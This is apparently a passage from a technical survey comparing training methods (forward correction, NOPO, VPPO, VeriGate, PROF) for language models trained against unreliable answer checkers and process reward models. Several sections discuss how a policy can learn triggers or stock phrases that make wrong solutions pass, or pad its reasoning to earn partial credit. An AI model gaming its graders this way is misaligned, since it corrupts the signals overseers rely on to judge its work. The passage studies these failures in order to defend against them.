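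When half of the reference answers were wrong, the forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. None of the five modified training methods they tried gained more than 2 points over GRPO on every benchmark. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct labels.

A correction based on average error rates treats problems with wrong reference answers the same as correctly labelled ones, even though J differs between them. On a correctly labelled problem, J is about 1. When the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct solution, so β is 1. It also accepts the wrong solutions that match the reference, so J is −α, which is negative. With β set to 0.5, a solution that repeats the wrong reference gets a weight of +0.5 and a correct solution gets −0.5. The policy already tended to make these particular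 mistakes, so it earned the rewards easily. When all the labels were wrong, its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels.

Human annotation errors caused similar problems. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 62%. Policies trained on the original examples with the forward correction, which adjusts for the labels' error rate, were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than policies trained on the repaired examples.

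These experiments graded final answers and query results. A PRM could cause the same problem if it consistently passed the flawed steps that a policy already tended to write. Neither correction works against false acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger, because α rises as the policy learns the trigger, and J can fall to zero. Rescaling the rewards cannot separate right solutions from wrong ones when both always pass.

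### Learning only from rejections

Some graders make one error much more often than the other. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this imbalance for whole solutions written by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The ranges in the table cover both models.

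| Grader | Rejected solutions that were wrong | Passed solutions that were wrong | Wrong solutions that it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, three sets of programming problems | 100% | 20–67% | 82–91% |
| Partial constraint checks, logic puzzles | 100% | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| The model itself, OlympiadBench | 96–97% | 44–46% | 9–13% |

Their method, NOPO, gives passed solutions no direct reward and makes rejected ones less likely. For a rejected solution y, the loss is

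(2/κ) × log(1 + (π(y) / π_ref(y))^κ)

where π(y) is the policy's probability of writing y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, and κ is a positive constant. The push against y weakens once the policy is much less likely to write it than the reference model is. This keeps training from suppressing the same mistakes without limit.

NOPO then multiplies the loss by the share of the group that passed. If two of eight solutions pass, the six rejected ones get a weight of 0.25. If none pass, the weight is zero, because lowering the probability of every sample doesn't show the policy what to write instead. NOPO, like GRPO, learns nothing from groups in which every solution fails.

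The researchers measured the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks. With the 4-billion-parameter model, NOPO reached 52.9% and GRPO 48.9%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, NOPO reached 52.1% and GRPO 48.3%. This measure favours methods that preserve variety, and it does not show how often a single attempt succeeds.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the model graded its own solutions to OlympiadBench problems. NOPO scored 75.3% against GRPO's 74.4% with the smaller model, and 76.5% against 77.0% with the larger one. False rejections are probably not the main reason, because the table's underlying figures imply a false rejection rate (β) of about 0.5% for the smaller model. Its false acceptance rate (α), however, is about 88%, so there were few rejections to learn from.

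NOPO is more vulnerable when rejections are wrong, and tests can wrongly reject solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. The group weight can make such errors worse. If all eight solutions to an easy problem are correct and the grader rejects one, the weight is 7/8, so NOPO pushes hard against a correct solution. Rejections are most likely to be mistakes on easy problems like this one.

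Ignoring passes also gives only partial protection against triggers. In the earlier example of a phrase that makes wrong solutions pass, suppressing the rejected solutions shifts probability to the correct and wrong solutions that pass. If these keep their original ratio, the policy again ends up 93% correct. NOPO may slow the spread of a phrase from one problem to another because it never rewards the phrase directly, but the experiments did not include planted triggers.

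### Rewarding the steps before the first error

NOPO penalises every step of a rejected solution, including the sound ones. To preserve sound early steps, Liu and colleagues used VPPO (Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization), which has two graders. An outcome checker checks whether the final answer is right. If it is wrong, a PRM searches for the first flawed step, and the text before that step earns partial credit.

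VPPO gives every word in a correct solution a value of 1. In a failed solution, it gives words in the credited opening a value of γ, between 0 and 1, and later words a value of 0. It averages these values within each solution, averages the results over the group, and subtracts this group mean from each word's value. It does not divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose one of four solutions is correct, the credited opening makes up 40% of each failed solution, and γ is 0.5. The group mean is (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.4. The correct solution gets an advantage of 0.6, the credited openings get 0.1, and the rest of each failed solution gets −0.4. If all four had failed, the mean would be 0.2, the openings would get 0.3, and the rest would get −0.2. The policy can therefore learn from a group in which every solution failed, which it couldn't do under GRPO.

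On problems the policy usually solves, the mean can exceed γ, in which case sound openings would again get a negative advantage. The researchers found that replacing these negative values with zero worked better for stronger starting models.

Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which solutions are paths through a tree of H steps and few paths are correct. They prove that the number of samples needed grows roughly as 2^H/H when training on final answers, but roughly as H with VPPO. The measured gains in average accuracy were under two points.

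VPPO uses a strict threshold because flagging an error too early does less harm than a false acceptance, which gives credit to flawed steps. As a further precaution, VPPO can withhold credit from some of the reasoning just before the flagged step.

On problems it never solves, a policy could also learn to earn this credit by writing a long opening of obvious but unhelpful statements and making its mistake near the end. This resembles the planning without solving that Cheng and colleagues observed. Correct solutions still earn more than any opening can, but VPPO's outcome checker limits this behavior only on problems the policy sometimes solves.

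### Using step grades only when every answer fails

VeriGate, by Agrawal and colleagues, restricts the PRM further by using it only when the outcome checker rejects every answer in a group. If a group contains both right and wrong final answers, training is the same as ordinary GRPO, so PRM errors don't affect training where the outcome checker can already separate good solutions from bad ones.

On hard data, however, the PRM is in use most of the time. Even after one pass through the data, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy earned no reward on 78.2% of DAPO-MATH problems, compared with 39.9% of MATH problems.

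When the PRM takes over, VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. It then subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Cheng and colleagues found that training on summed scores collapsed quickly, and VeriGate could have the same weakness. Summing favors long solutions and early steps regardless of quality. If one failed solution has three steps that score 0.9 each and another has six that score 0.5 each, the mean sum is 1.77. The first step of the weaker solution has a sum of 3.0, the highest in the group, while the last step of the better one has a sum of only 0.9 and gets a negative advantage.

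The researchers prove that adding the same amount to every sum in a group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, changes nothing. The proof does not cover a stock phrase that appears in only one of eight solutions, because the phrase raises only that solution's sums. It also does not cover a phrase that raises every step's score equally, because even that adds more to the sums of early steps.

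The 1.5-billion-parameter policy did about as well on GSM8K with this method as with answer checks alone, and much better than with PRM scores alone. Agrawal and colleagues report average gains across six benchmarks of about 20% for that policy and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These are probably relative gains rather than percentage points.

The gate depends on the outcome checker. If the checker rejects every correct solution in a group, the PRM can still favour some of them, which limits the harm from these false rejections. But on a problem that the policy never solves, a single false acceptance prevents the PRM from being used, and training rewards the wrong answer.

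### Using step grades to choose training examples

An outcome checker passes solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROF, a method that uses a process reward model (PRM) to filter these out. The policy generates more solutions than it will train on, and PROF ranks those with correct final answers by their average step score and drops the lowest. The remaining solutions get their rewards from the outcome checker alone.

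PROF also chooses how many correct and wrong solutions to drop so that the two groups are as balanced as possible. If six of eight solutions are correct and training uses four, it keeps the two correct solutions with the highest PRM scores and both wrong ones. The ranking penalises correct solutions with only one step or too many steps, which limits one way to exploit the PRM.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. "Blended" training used the same PRM but added its scores to the reward.

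| Starting model | GRPO | Blended | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |

Adding the PRM's scores to the reward lowered accuracy, while using them to select examples raised it. However, the larger model scored lower on AIME 2024 with PROF (17.5%) than with GRPO (20.6%), although that test has only 30 problems.

Ye and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check the correct solutions that PROF dropped, and it found flawed reasoning in 30.1%. If that judgement is accurate, about 70% of these solutions were sound. Some of these losses were by design, because PROF also drops solutions to balance the group. When the PRM falsely rejects a solution, PROF removes it from training but does not penalise it. However, if the PRM always gives low scores to one kind of solution, such as those with self-correction, the policy will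 still rarely be rewarded for that kind.

A false acceptance by the PRM leaves flawed reasoning in the training data, as ordinary GRPO would. The policy can also gradually adopt whatever style the PRM scores highly, but only in solutions that pass the outcome check. An empty response is therefore a poor strategy, unless the outcome checker also wrongly accepts it.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Error it mainly guards against | What it costs | Tested against triggerable errors in training? |
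|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Strong Verification | Both, relative to the strong verifier | Strong checks | No, not used in training |
| Backward correction | Random errors of both kinds | Estimates of α and β, noisier updates | No |
| Forward correction | Random errors, especially false rejections | An estimate of β | No, and it failed on labels from the model's own mistakes |
| NOPO | False acceptances of whole solutions | Direct rewards for correct solutions | Not with planted triggers |
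| VPPO | Penalties for sound steps in failed solutions | PRM scores for failed solutions | No |
| VeriGate | Lost signal when every answer fails, and exploitation of the PRM | PRM scores for those groups | Yes, with a PRM that the policy could exploit |
| PROF | Right answers with flawed reasoning | Extra solutions and PRM scores | Only indirectly, against blended rewards |

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence during training against false acceptances that a model can trigger. Each study covered one task or a few models. VeriGate is one of the seven, but its test covered exploitation of the process reward model, not of the outcome checker that controls the gate.

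The choice of method depends on which verdict is more reliable, which an audit before training can help establish. NOPO assumes that passes are unreliable, while VPPO, VeriGate and PROF all reward solutions for passing the outcome check. With a weak set of program tests, those three would reinforce the same wrong programs as ordinary GRPO. With a rule-based checker that often rejects correct answers but rarely accepts wrong ones, NOPO would learn only from the rejections, which are the less reliable verdict.
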